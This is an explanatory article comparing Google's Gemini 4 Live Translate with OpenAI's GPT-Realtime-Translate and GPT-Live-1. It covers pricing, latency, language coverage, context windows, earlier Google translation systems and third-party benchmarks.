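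The translated speech accounts for 86% of the cost, so the length of the translation affects it more than the length of the talk. If the translation of a one-hour talk lasts 72 minutes, the cost for one language rises from $2.21 to $2.58. If the speaker pauses often and the translation contains only 45 minutes of speech, the cost falls to $1.73, provided Google doesn't charge for silence in the output.

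A two-way conversation needs two sessions but doesn't cost twice as much. Both sessions receive the full hour of speech, which costs $0.63 in total. Each session produces audio only when someone speaks the language it translates from, so together they produce about an hour of translation, which costs $1.89. The total is $2.52, again assuming that silence is free.

Google's charge doesn't have to rise with the number of listeners. If 200 people in a lecture hall want a Hindi translation, the organiser can run one session for $2.21 and send the same audio to all of them. Opening a separate session for each phone would cost $441.

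These estimates assume that Google charges for each second of audio only once. In a long session the model also uses earlier speech, and the cost would be higher if Google charged for that speech again. A developer can check this with a ten-minute trial, which should cost about 37 cents if the assumption is right.

Google also offered the June model for free, with limits on use. Google uses customers' content to improve its products on the free plan, but not on the paid plan. According to AI Founders, human reviewers may also read what free users send and receive. A church could reasonably test the free plan with a sermon it has already published, but a clinic shouldn't use it for conversations with patients.

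## How does it differ from Google's earlier live translation?

In Google's test, Gemini 4 Live Translate starts speaking sooner and translates more accurately than the June model, Gemini 3.5 Live Translate. It covers about the same languages and has the same base. The larger changes came earlier. Between May 2025 and October 2026, speech translation in Google Meet grew from two languages to 63, and Google moved from specialised translation models to versions of Gemini.

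### From cascades to a direct translator in Meet

Google researchers built Translatotron, a direct speech-to-speech translation model, in 2019. Google Research's *Introducing Translatotron* says that it was the first such model the researchers knew of and that it could keep the speaker's voice. Google Meet didn't get spoken translation until May 2025. Before then, people on a call who needed a translation had to read captions, according to Engadget's *Google brings live translation to Meet, starting with Spanish*.

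Earlier systems for translating speech aloud were cascades, and Google has published two different figures for their delay. In September 2025, Google put it at "often 10-20 seconds". Two months later, Misiunas and Ablavatski put it at 4 to 5 seconds. Neither account explains the difference, but the figures may be measured from different points. If someone talks for 12 seconds and a cascade responds 4 seconds after they finish, the delay is 4 seconds from the end of the speech but 16 seconds from the start. Depending on which figure is used, the older systems' delay was either about twice as long as a two-second delay or five to ten times as long.

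That next step was a beta version of speech translation in Meet, which Google showed at its I/O developer conference in May 2025. The beta offered translation between English and Spanish to subscribers of Google's AI Pro and Ultra plans (Google, 2025, *Google I/O 2025*). 9to5Google reported that each person chose which language they would speak and which they wanted to hear, and that only one person on the call needed a subscription. Google added Italian, Portuguese, German and French by September. The project took about two years, though Fredric Lindstrom, who leads Meet's audio engineering, had guessed at the start that it might take five.

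The Meet system was a direct model built on AudioLM, an earlier Google model trained on sound. It translated while the speaker was still talking, usually with a two-second delay. The team had found that two to three seconds worked best, because shorter delays made the translation hard to understand and longer ones made conversation unnatural. Misiunas and Ablavatski note that computing time added to the two seconds, which covered only the wait built into the model.

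The system also worked with only the last 10 seconds of speech and had no access to the meaning of anything earlier, Google's Niklas Blum told heise online. Ten seconds is 25 words at 150 words a minute. Spanish uses "banco" for a bank that holds money and "orilla" for the bank of a river. If a speaker introduced a savings bank, talked about its architect for half a minute and then said "the bank collapsed in 1932", the system had to choose between the two words without the introduction. The Gemini translators that followed have room for more than an hour of speech, at the rate Google uses to count tokens.

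The model also had trouble with idioms. Google's engineers said in September 2025 that it translated most expressions literally. For example, the Spanish phrase "me estás tomando el pelo" means "you're pulling my leg", but its literal translation is "you're taking my hair". By January 2026, Blum was saying that the model could go beyond word-for-word translation and that this helped with idioms.

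Locaria's *TL;DR Google real time translation*, an outside test of the beta, similarly found the English–Spanish version promising for formal business and technical meetings but unreliable for informal or rapid talk, with choppy delivery and unnatural pauses. Locaria is a translation agency, so it has a commercial interest in the limits of automatic translation, but its complaint about idioms matches what Google's engineers said.

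Google ran a version of the new model on the Pixel 10 itself, but Misiunas and Ablavatski write that the phone also used a cascade to cover more languages. The direct model worked well only between English and five other languages. The two planned to make the delay more flexible so that the system could handle languages whose word order differs greatly from English, and they named Hindi as a promising candidate. This suggests that the delay in the 2025 system varied little from sentence to sentence.

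### The headphone beta of December 2025

On 12 December 2025, Google launched a beta of live speech translation through headphones in the Translate app, using Gemini 2.5 Flash Native Audio. "Native audio" means that the general model itself takes in and produces sound, so Google no longer needed to train a separate translation model for each language pair.

Google's language count jumped with the beta, which covered more than 70 languages, the same figure Google gave for the June and December 2026 models. The beta also detected the source language automatically, while Meet users still had to set theirs.

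For several months, Google therefore ran two different translators at the same time. According to Xu and Sainath, anyone with an Android phone in the United States, Mexico or India could use the beta to hear translations of dozens of languages. Companies that paid for Meet could choose from six languages, because Meet still used the specialised models.

The beta translated only one direction of a two-way conversation simultaneously, because the phone waited for its owner to finish speaking before playing the translation aloud.

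### Meet for business customers

Google opened Meet's speech translation to business customers on 27 January 2026, after a limited trial. According to *Speech translation in Google Meet now generally available for businesses* (Google, 2026), the feature translated in both directions between English and either Spanish, French, German, Portuguese or Italian, and played the translation over the original voice.

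The earlier system could translate only one language pair per meeting, and the pair had to include English. It therefore supported 5 of the 15 possible pairs among its six languages. A German and a Portuguese colleague could not use it to talk to each other unless one of them spoke English. If a Spanish colleague then joined, one more person had to go without translation, because only one pair could be active.

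People in conference rooms could also hear translations through the room's equipment, but Meet did not translate what they said. If a team in a Chicago meeting room called a colleague in Madrid, the team would hear the colleague translated into English, but the colleague would hear the team's original English.

In April, Google (2026) extended the feature to phones with the same languages, limit of one language pair, and restriction on conference rooms. These limits came from the product as much as the model, and the next release was supposed to remove most of them.

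### Gemini 3.5 Live Translate

Google released Gemini 3.5 Live Translate on 9 June 2026. It opened a public preview for developers and added the model to the Translate app worldwide on Android and iOS. A private preview in Meet was due that month for selected business customers. PPC Land (2026) called the release one of Google's broadest single-day launches of a translation product.

Google presented continuous speech as the main advance, contrasting the model, which translated while it listened, with turn-based systems. The contrast is fair for many products but overstates how new the method was at Google, because the Meet system had worked without waiting for pauses since 2025. Wheatley (2026), in *Google's Gemini 3.5 Live Translate enables realistic translation*, reported that Google's earlier efforts had always needed particular hardware, such as its own phones and earbuds, but the headphone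 beta ran on other companies' Android phones.

The June model combined continuous translation with support for more than 70 languages, which neither Meet nor the beta had done. Meet had offered continuous translation for only a few languages. The beta had supported many languages but waited for the phone's owner to finish before speaking the translation aloud.

Continuous translation finishes sooner. If someone speaks for 12 seconds and the translation is equally long, a translator that waits for them to stop finishes after 24 seconds, while one that starts after three seconds and keeps pace finishes after 15. But for nine of those seconds, the phone plays the translation while the person is still speaking, and its microphone can pick up both voices. Echo is therefore a bigger problem when continuous translation plays through a loudspeaker, which may be one reason Google worked on echo for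 the December model.

Android users also got a "listening mode", which plays the translation through the phone's earpiece. Someone without headphones on a guided tour can hold the phone to their ear as if taking a call.

#### More than 2,000 combinations in one meeting

Google planned a larger change to Meet than to the Translate app. It promised more than 70 languages instead of five besides English, and more than 2,000 language combinations in a single meeting. Real meetings need far fewer combinations (six for four people who each speak a different language), but the change was useful because translation would no longer have to be to or from English. The German and Portuguese colleagues could each speak their own language, and a Spanish colleague could join them.

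Most customers had to wait until autumn for the wider release, which Google (2026) announced in *Real-time speech translation in Google Meet expands to 63 languages* and began rolling out on 22 October. Steele (2026) explains in *Google Meet expands real-time translation across 63 languages* that participants could turn on translation for themselves at any point in a meeting and choose the language they wanted to hear. Meet then detected what the others were speaking. HelenTech's *Google Meet の音声翻訳、63 言語の任意の組み合わせに対応。自動言語検出も追加* (2026) confirms that any combination of the 63 languages works.

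That was slightly less than Google had promised in June. Sixty-three languages make 1,953 pairs (63 × 62 / 2), just short of 2,000, or 3,906 if each direction is counted separately. The missing languages matter more to users than the missing pairs, because a person whose language is not on the list gets no translation of their speech.

#### The trial with Grab

Grab, a ride-hailing company in Southeast Asia, tried the June model on calls between drivers and travellers at pickup points. The two people need to agree on an exact spot, and a driver who hears "the north exit" when the traveller said "not the north exit" will go to the wrong place.

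Google said Grab's users make more than 10 million voice calls a month on its platform, but did not say how many of them the model translated. PPC Land points out that Google described a test, not a finished deployment. Google's announcement included no results, such as how often drivers and travellers found each other without calling again.

#### The missing delay figures

Google can be criticized for giving no figure for the delay at launch. It said only that the translation stays "just a few seconds behind the speaker". Google DeepMind's model card explains how to measure the delay but gives no results.

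Meet customers had the most reason to want those numbers, because Google had published a two-second delay for their existing system and they couldn't tell whether its replacement would be faster or slower. Journalists could only report general impressions. Wheatley described a delay of "a couple of seconds" and compared it to long-distance calls in the days of rotary phones.

By August, Google DeepMind's updated card referred readers to a separate evaluation page. GeekRadar reports that the June model had a start delay of 3.20 seconds in the December test, longer than the two-second figure for the 2025 system. This doesn't prove that the June model was slower, because the two-second figure excluded computing time and came from a different kind of measurement.

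Some developers had delays far longer than any of these figures. In *Gemini-3.5-live-translate-preview started having long audio and text translation delays*, a team already using the model in a working product reported that, from 25 August 2026, translations on Google's free plan stopped while the speaker continued and, in some tests, arrived more than a minute late. The team compared free and paid access with the same app, audio, network and settings. This is one team's report, but if it is right, the fault probably lay in how Google ran the free service and not in the model's rule for waiting, so delays measured under good conditions wouldn't reveal it.

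### What changed in December 2026

The December release is a smaller change than the move from Meet's specialised models to Gemini. The base model is the same as in June, so the improvements probably come mostly from further training or from changes in how Google runs the model. Better results between English and Hindi fit Misiunas and Ablavatski's 2025 goal of making the wait more flexible for languages with different word order.

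Google began moving Meet's translation to Gemini 4 Live Translate on 2 December and announced the change the next day, according to ケータイ Watch's *Google Meetの翻訳も「Gemini 4 Live Translate」へ、待機時間が2秒未満に短縮* (2026). The 63-language version had started to reach customers only six weeks earlier, and business accounts have to wait longer than personal subscribers. Some companies may therefore have had little time with the old model before the new one replaces it.

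The table sorts the changes Google announced, as McNeal, GeekRadar and TrustList report them. It leaves out the one measured change for the worse, a longer average delay between the speaker and the translation.

| Status | Feature | Gemini 4 Live Translate compared with the June model |
|---|---|---|
| New | Preset voices | Developers can choose a ready-made voice for the translation |
| New | Smart glasses | Google is bringing the translator to glasses as well as phones and computers |
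| Improved | Start | The first translated sound comes sooner |
| Improved | Accuracy | Translations contain fewer or less serious errors, and Google reports gains for languages with very different word order |
| Improved | Echo | The model is less likely to translate its own voice from a loudspeaker |
| Unchanged | Base | Both models build mainly on Gemini 3 Pro |
| Unchanged | Languages | Google gives the same total of more than 70 |
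| Unchanged | Output | Both models produce translated speech and text |
| Unchanged | Headphones | Any ordinary pair works with the Translate app |

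## How does it compare with OpenAI's translation products?

OpenAI's closest equivalent is GPT-Realtime-Translate, a translation model for developers. It costs about 7% less than Google's model for a one-hour talk, but it can produce speech in only 13 languages. OpenAI also has GPT-Live, the voice mode of its ChatGPT assistant, which can interpret if asked. The launch reports give no translation score or delay for either product, so published results don't yet show whether Google or OpenAI translates better.

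### GPT-Realtime-Translate

OpenAI released this model on 7 May 2026, about a month before Google's June model. According to OpenAI's *Advancing voice intelligence with new models in the API* (2026), it translates speech from more than 70 languages while the speaker is still talking. An app opens a session for one target language, streams the speech, and receives translated audio with transcripts in both languages. Like Google's June model, OpenAI's model can't call outside software.

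The translator that OpenAI released in May was still its translation model in early November 2026, according to its developer guide, *Realtime translation*. By then, OpenAI had updated the conversational model it released alongside the translator. The guide recommends the newer version, GPT-Realtime-2.1, for assistants.

### GPT-Live as an interpreter

GPT-Live-1, the model behind ChatGPT's voice mode, became available to developers on 10 September 2026. It can listen and speak at the same time, and passes harder questions to a second model in the background. OpenAI's *Build more natural voice experiences with GPT‑Live‑1 in the API* (2026) does not list translation among the model's main strengths, which include handling interruptions, background noise and phone calls. According to OpenAI's *GPT-Live 1*, the model also does not work with the dedicated connection that developers use for GPT-Realtime-Translate.

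A simultaneous interpreter has to talk over people, which a good conversational model learns not to do. The language-learning company Speak found that GPT-Live-1 interrupted learners almost 80% less often than earlier turn-based systems, because it gave them more time to think. An interpreter that waited like this would fall far behind a tour guide it was translating. A general assistant might also answer a question instead of translating it.

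GPT-Live-1's advantage is that developers can give it instructions. They can set its tone and pace and make it more likely to recognise particular words, such as product names. Google's June translator did not accept such instructions. A company that needs formal language or its own vocabulary might therefore try GPT-Live-1 for short exchanges, but OpenAI has not published translation results that would indicate how well this works.

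The table compares the three models on the same points:

| | Gemini 4 Live Translate | GPT-Realtime-Translate | GPT-Live-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Languages understood | More than 70 | More than 70 | No number given |
| Languages spoken | More than 70 | 13 | No number given |
| Price for a one-hour talk | $2.21 | $2.04 | $3.00, plus the background model |
| Context window | 128,000 tokens | 16,000 tokens | No number given |
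| Voice | Imitates the speaker, or a preset voice | No claim to imitate the speaker | Preset voices, with custom voices through OpenAI's sales team |
| Ordinary users can get it in | Google Translate and Google Meet | Apps that other companies build | ChatGPT |

### Thirteen output languages

If OpenAI's model understands 70 languages and the 13 it speaks are among them, the number of directed pairs is:

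70 × 13 − 13 = 897

The subtraction removes the 13 cases in which the source and target are the same language. In its guide to the June model, Google describes translation "between 70+ languages". If that means any language into any other, Google covers 4,830 directed pairs, more than five times as many.

The gap is much wider for conversations, because the model has to translate into both people's languages. Thirteen output languages make 78 pairs (13 × 12 / 2), compared with 2,415 for 70 languages. If a patient speaks a language that OpenAI's model can translate from but not into, the doctor can hear the patient in English, but the clinic would need another system to translate the doctor's answers.

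The limit may not matter for a broadcast. A company that streams a product launch in English and wants Spanish and French audio needs two directed pairs, and OpenAI's model covers both.

### Which one is cheaper

OpenAI's *gpt-realtime-translate* lists a price of $0.034 (3.4 cents) per minute of audio, or $2.04 an hour.

*谷歌上新Gemini 4 Live* (2026), a Chinese news report by 财闻, puts the combined price of audio input and output for Gemini 4 Live Translate at about $0.0368 a minute. This matches the June translator's price, so a launch report that implied Google had cut the price to the level of its conversational model is probably wrong.

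The two companies charge in different ways, so the cheaper model depends on how much silence there is. Google charges separately for the speech it receives and the translation it produces. OpenAI charges by the duration of the audio, and it tells developers to keep streaming during pauses. If Google doesn't charge for silence in its output, an hour of source audio costs:

$0.315 + $1.89 × s

Here s is the number of hours of translated speech. Google's cost equals OpenAI's $2.04 when s is about 0.91, or 55 minutes. Google's model is cheaper if there is less translated speech than that, for example when the speaker pauses often.

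Conversations have far more silence, because each person listens for much of the time. The table assumes that only one person speaks at a time, that the speech fills the hour, and that each translation is as long as the original:

| One hour | Google | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Talk without long pauses, one target language | $2.21 | $2.04 |
| The same talk into five languages | $11.03 | $10.20 |
| Two people, translated in both directions | $2.52 | $4.08 |
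| Four people with four languages, separate sessions | $9.45 | $24.48 |

The last row follows OpenAI's advice to keep each speaker's audio separate, since mixing the voices makes it harder to tell who is speaking. Translating each of the four people into three languages takes 12 sessions. OpenAI charges the full rate for all 12, even though nine are silent at any moment. A developer who accepts the drawback of mixing the voices could save money by running one session per target language.

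Google still has a free plan for developers, according to 财闻. OpenAI doesn't offer its translator on its free plan. OpenAI's lowest paid tier allows 50 minutes of audio per minute, enough for about 50 sessions at once, so a small conference is unlikely to reach the limit.

### Memory and voice

OpenAI's model has a context window of 16,000 tokens, an eighth the size of Google's, and an output limit of 2,000 tokens, compared with Google's 64,000. The companies may divide sound into tokens differently, so these ratios may not hold for minutes of speech. At Google's rate of 25 tokens a second, OpenAI's context window would hold less than 11 minutes of speech, and its output limit would allow 80 seconds. But OpenAI recommends the model for lectures and earnings calls, which last much longer, so it must either use fewer tokens per second or discard older speech and apply the output limit to something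 shorter than a session.

Either way, Google's model can probably draw on more of the earlier speech. If a lecturer explains an unusual name at the start and uses it again 40 minutes later, OpenAI's model is more likely to have lost the explanation. Google's model has this advantage only if its session lasts that long, which a 15-minute limit would prevent.

Both translators have little information about recent events. OpenAI's model has a knowledge cutoff of 30 September 2024, about four months before that of Google's June model.

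Google claims that its model has the highest speaker similarity among the systems it compared. OpenAI does not claim that its translator sounds like the original speaker. It lists voice consistency among the things developers should test, and the only output setting in its examples is the language. A listener who wants to recognise a relative's voice has more reason to try Google's model, though the only evidence of the resemblance is Google's own claim.

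### What Google's comparison shows about its rivals

Google also tested other companies' translators. 财闻 reports one of those results, for Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 LiveTranslate:

| Model | Quality score | Start delay |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Live Translate | 0.64 | 1.83 seconds |
| Qwen 3.8 LiveTranslate | 0.66 | 3.41 seconds |
| Gemini 3.5 Live Translate | 0.54 | 3.20 seconds |

Alibaba's model scored 0.02 higher for accuracy, but Google's started 1.58 seconds sooner, so both could be on the Pareto frontier that Google describes. The accuracy difference could be due to chance, since the worst-case margin of error for a test of this size is about 0.04. 财闻 gives no word lag for Alibaba's model, which might follow the speaker more closely after its late start, as Google's June model did.

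The launch reports give no such figures for GPT-Realtime-Translate, so it is unclear whether Google included it. The figures they give for other OpenAI models are for conversation. According to Sina's *0.39秒就能开口！谷歌发布Gemini 4系列两款音频模型 响应速度超OpenAI* (2026), GPT-Realtime-2.1 took 1.21 seconds to start its reply, and GPT-Live-1 took 1.24 or 1.34 seconds, depending on the version. Reply times and translation start delays are measured from different points, so these figures don't show that OpenAI starts translating sooner than Google's translator, which has a start delay of 1.83 seconds. Gemini 4 Live's 0.39 seconds can't be compared with that delay for the same reason.

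Sina attributes the conversational timings to Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models independently, though Google published them. Google DeepMind ran the translation test itself, which leaves several questions about whether it was fair:

- **Connection:** Google reached its own model through the Gemini Live API. The reports don't explain how it ran Alibaba's. A longer route to a rival's servers would add to the start delay, though an extra 0.2 seconds would account for only an eighth of the gap.
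- **Judge:** If Google's automated judge is a Gemini model, it might prefer wording that resembles its own.
- **Language pairs:** Google chose the 12 pairs. A company naturally works hardest on the cases it measures, so its model may do better on them than on others.

Alibaba's higher score is some evidence that the test didn't strongly favour Google. It isn't evidence about OpenAI's translator, which might have scored above or below both.

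### The 12.5% claim for Indian languages

OpenAI's launch announcement quotes Prateek Sachan, co-founder of BolnaAI, a company that builds voice systems for India. He says that in BolnaAI's tests on Hindi, Tamil and Telugu, GPT-Realtime-Translate had word error rates 12.5% lower than any other model. He also says more tasks were successful, but doesn't give a number.

The word error rate counts the changes needed to turn a system's text into a reference text:

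WER = (S + D + I) / N

S is the number of wrong words, D the number of missing words, I the number of extra words, and N the number of words in the reference. "12.5% lower" probably means a relative reduction, for example from 16 errors per 100 words to 14. The announcement doesn't give the rates.

The measure works well for transcription, where there is usually one correct answer. It works badly for translation, where there are many. Take the reference "I lost the key at the hotel", which has seven words:

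| Translation | Changes needed | Word error rate | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the hotel I lost the key | 6 | 86% | Correct |
| I found the key at the hotel | 1 | 14% | Reversed |

The correct translation gets a much worse score. The announcement is unclear about which text BolnaAI scored. If BolnaAI measured how well the model transcribed Indian speakers, the result is useful evidence that the model can handle their pronunciation, but little evidence of how well it translates.

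The result can't settle the comparison with Google. It appeared on 7 May, before Google released the June model or its successor, and OpenAI chose which customers to quote. Two other customers in the announcement, Deutsche Telekom and Vimeo, illustrate uses for the model in customer support and product videos but provide no measurements.

### Tests by other companies

Yahya Saleh, a developer of the translation service VoiceFrom, compared OpenAI's model with VoiceFrom, Google Meet and two other services in *I benchmarked OpenAI's new GPT-Realtime-Translate*. All five translated the same recordings, in eight language pairs. A language model marked the errors in each segment ten times, and a formula combined the results after outliers were removed.

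VoiceFrom's system was more accurate than OpenAI's in six of the eight pairs. OpenAI's was faster, with a median delay of 5.4 seconds compared with 7.3 for VoiceFrom's. Google Meet was the fastest but by far the least accurate.

Meet was probably still using the specialised models from 2025 when Saleh tested it, so its poor result does not indicate how well Gemini 4 Live Translate would do. OpenAI's 5.4 seconds also does not show that its translator is slower than Google's, which has a word lag of 4.81. Saleh measured the time from when a phrase is spoken to when its translation starts to play, took the median instead of the average, and used different recordings.

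Gradium, which also sells speech translation, compared its system with GPT-Realtime-Translate and Google's June model, and says its own has the highest accuracy and the lowest delay. Its system beat Google's on both accuracy measures but only matched OpenAI's on one of them, which suggests that OpenAI's translator was ahead of Google's June model on that measure. Google's quality score has risen since then, and Gradium tested on its own recordings of everyday conversation, so this order may not hold today or on other recordings.

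VoiceFrom and Gradium each have a product to sell, and each found its own to be the most accurate or close to it. Saleh has at least published the test software, so others can check the method or add Gemini 4 Live Translate to the comparison.

Academic research has not filled the gap. *Machine interpreting competitiveness* (Ding, 2026) compared automatic interpreting systems between English and Chinese but left out both companies' products. Ding wanted finished products that the public could use and that provided text in both languages. When Ding collected the data, Google Meet's speech translation was in beta and available only to some subscribers, and OpenAI's speech API required programming. Google's translator is now in a free app, and developers can get transcripts in both languages from either company's API, so a similar study could include both companies' products with a little programming.

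### Choosing between them

Google's model is the easier choice for the visitor on the Chicago boat because it is already in a free translation app. The visitor could use GPT-Realtime-Translate only if the boat company or another developer built an app with it. ChatGPT's voice mode needs no programming and may be handy for a few questions at a ticket desk, where people take turns speaking anyway.

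Google's model also suits services whose customers speak many languages, since it can translate into far more of them than OpenAI's can. It should be cheaper for phone calls and meetings, as long as Google doesn't charge for silence in its output.

OpenAI's model has an advantage for a European hospital or public office that has to keep speech within the European Union. OpenAI says its Realtime API fully supports storing and processing data there for EU-based applications, while Google's enterprise documentation for the June translator listed only "global" availability. But OpenAI also runs automatic checks during sessions and can halt a conversation that seems to break its rules on harmful content. If a witness in a police interview repeats a violent threat, such a check might stop the translation.

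Developers may find OpenAI's model easier to use in a web browser because it supports WebRTC, a live audio standard that handles playback and sampling rates, both of which can go wrong with Google's raw audio stream. It also has a command for ending a session, which the app sends when the speaker finishes. The service then delivers the rest of the translation before confirming that the session has closed. With Google's model, the developer has to decide how long to wait for the last words.

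For translating a long talk into Spanish or French, the two models differ little in price and language coverage, so the choice depends on accuracy and delay. OpenAI advises developers to measure the wait for the first translated sound and the wait at the end of a sentence, and to have bilingual people review the results, but it publishes no figures for either delay. An organiser could run ten hours of past talks through both models for about $42, though most of the expense of the test would be paying bilingual reviewers.
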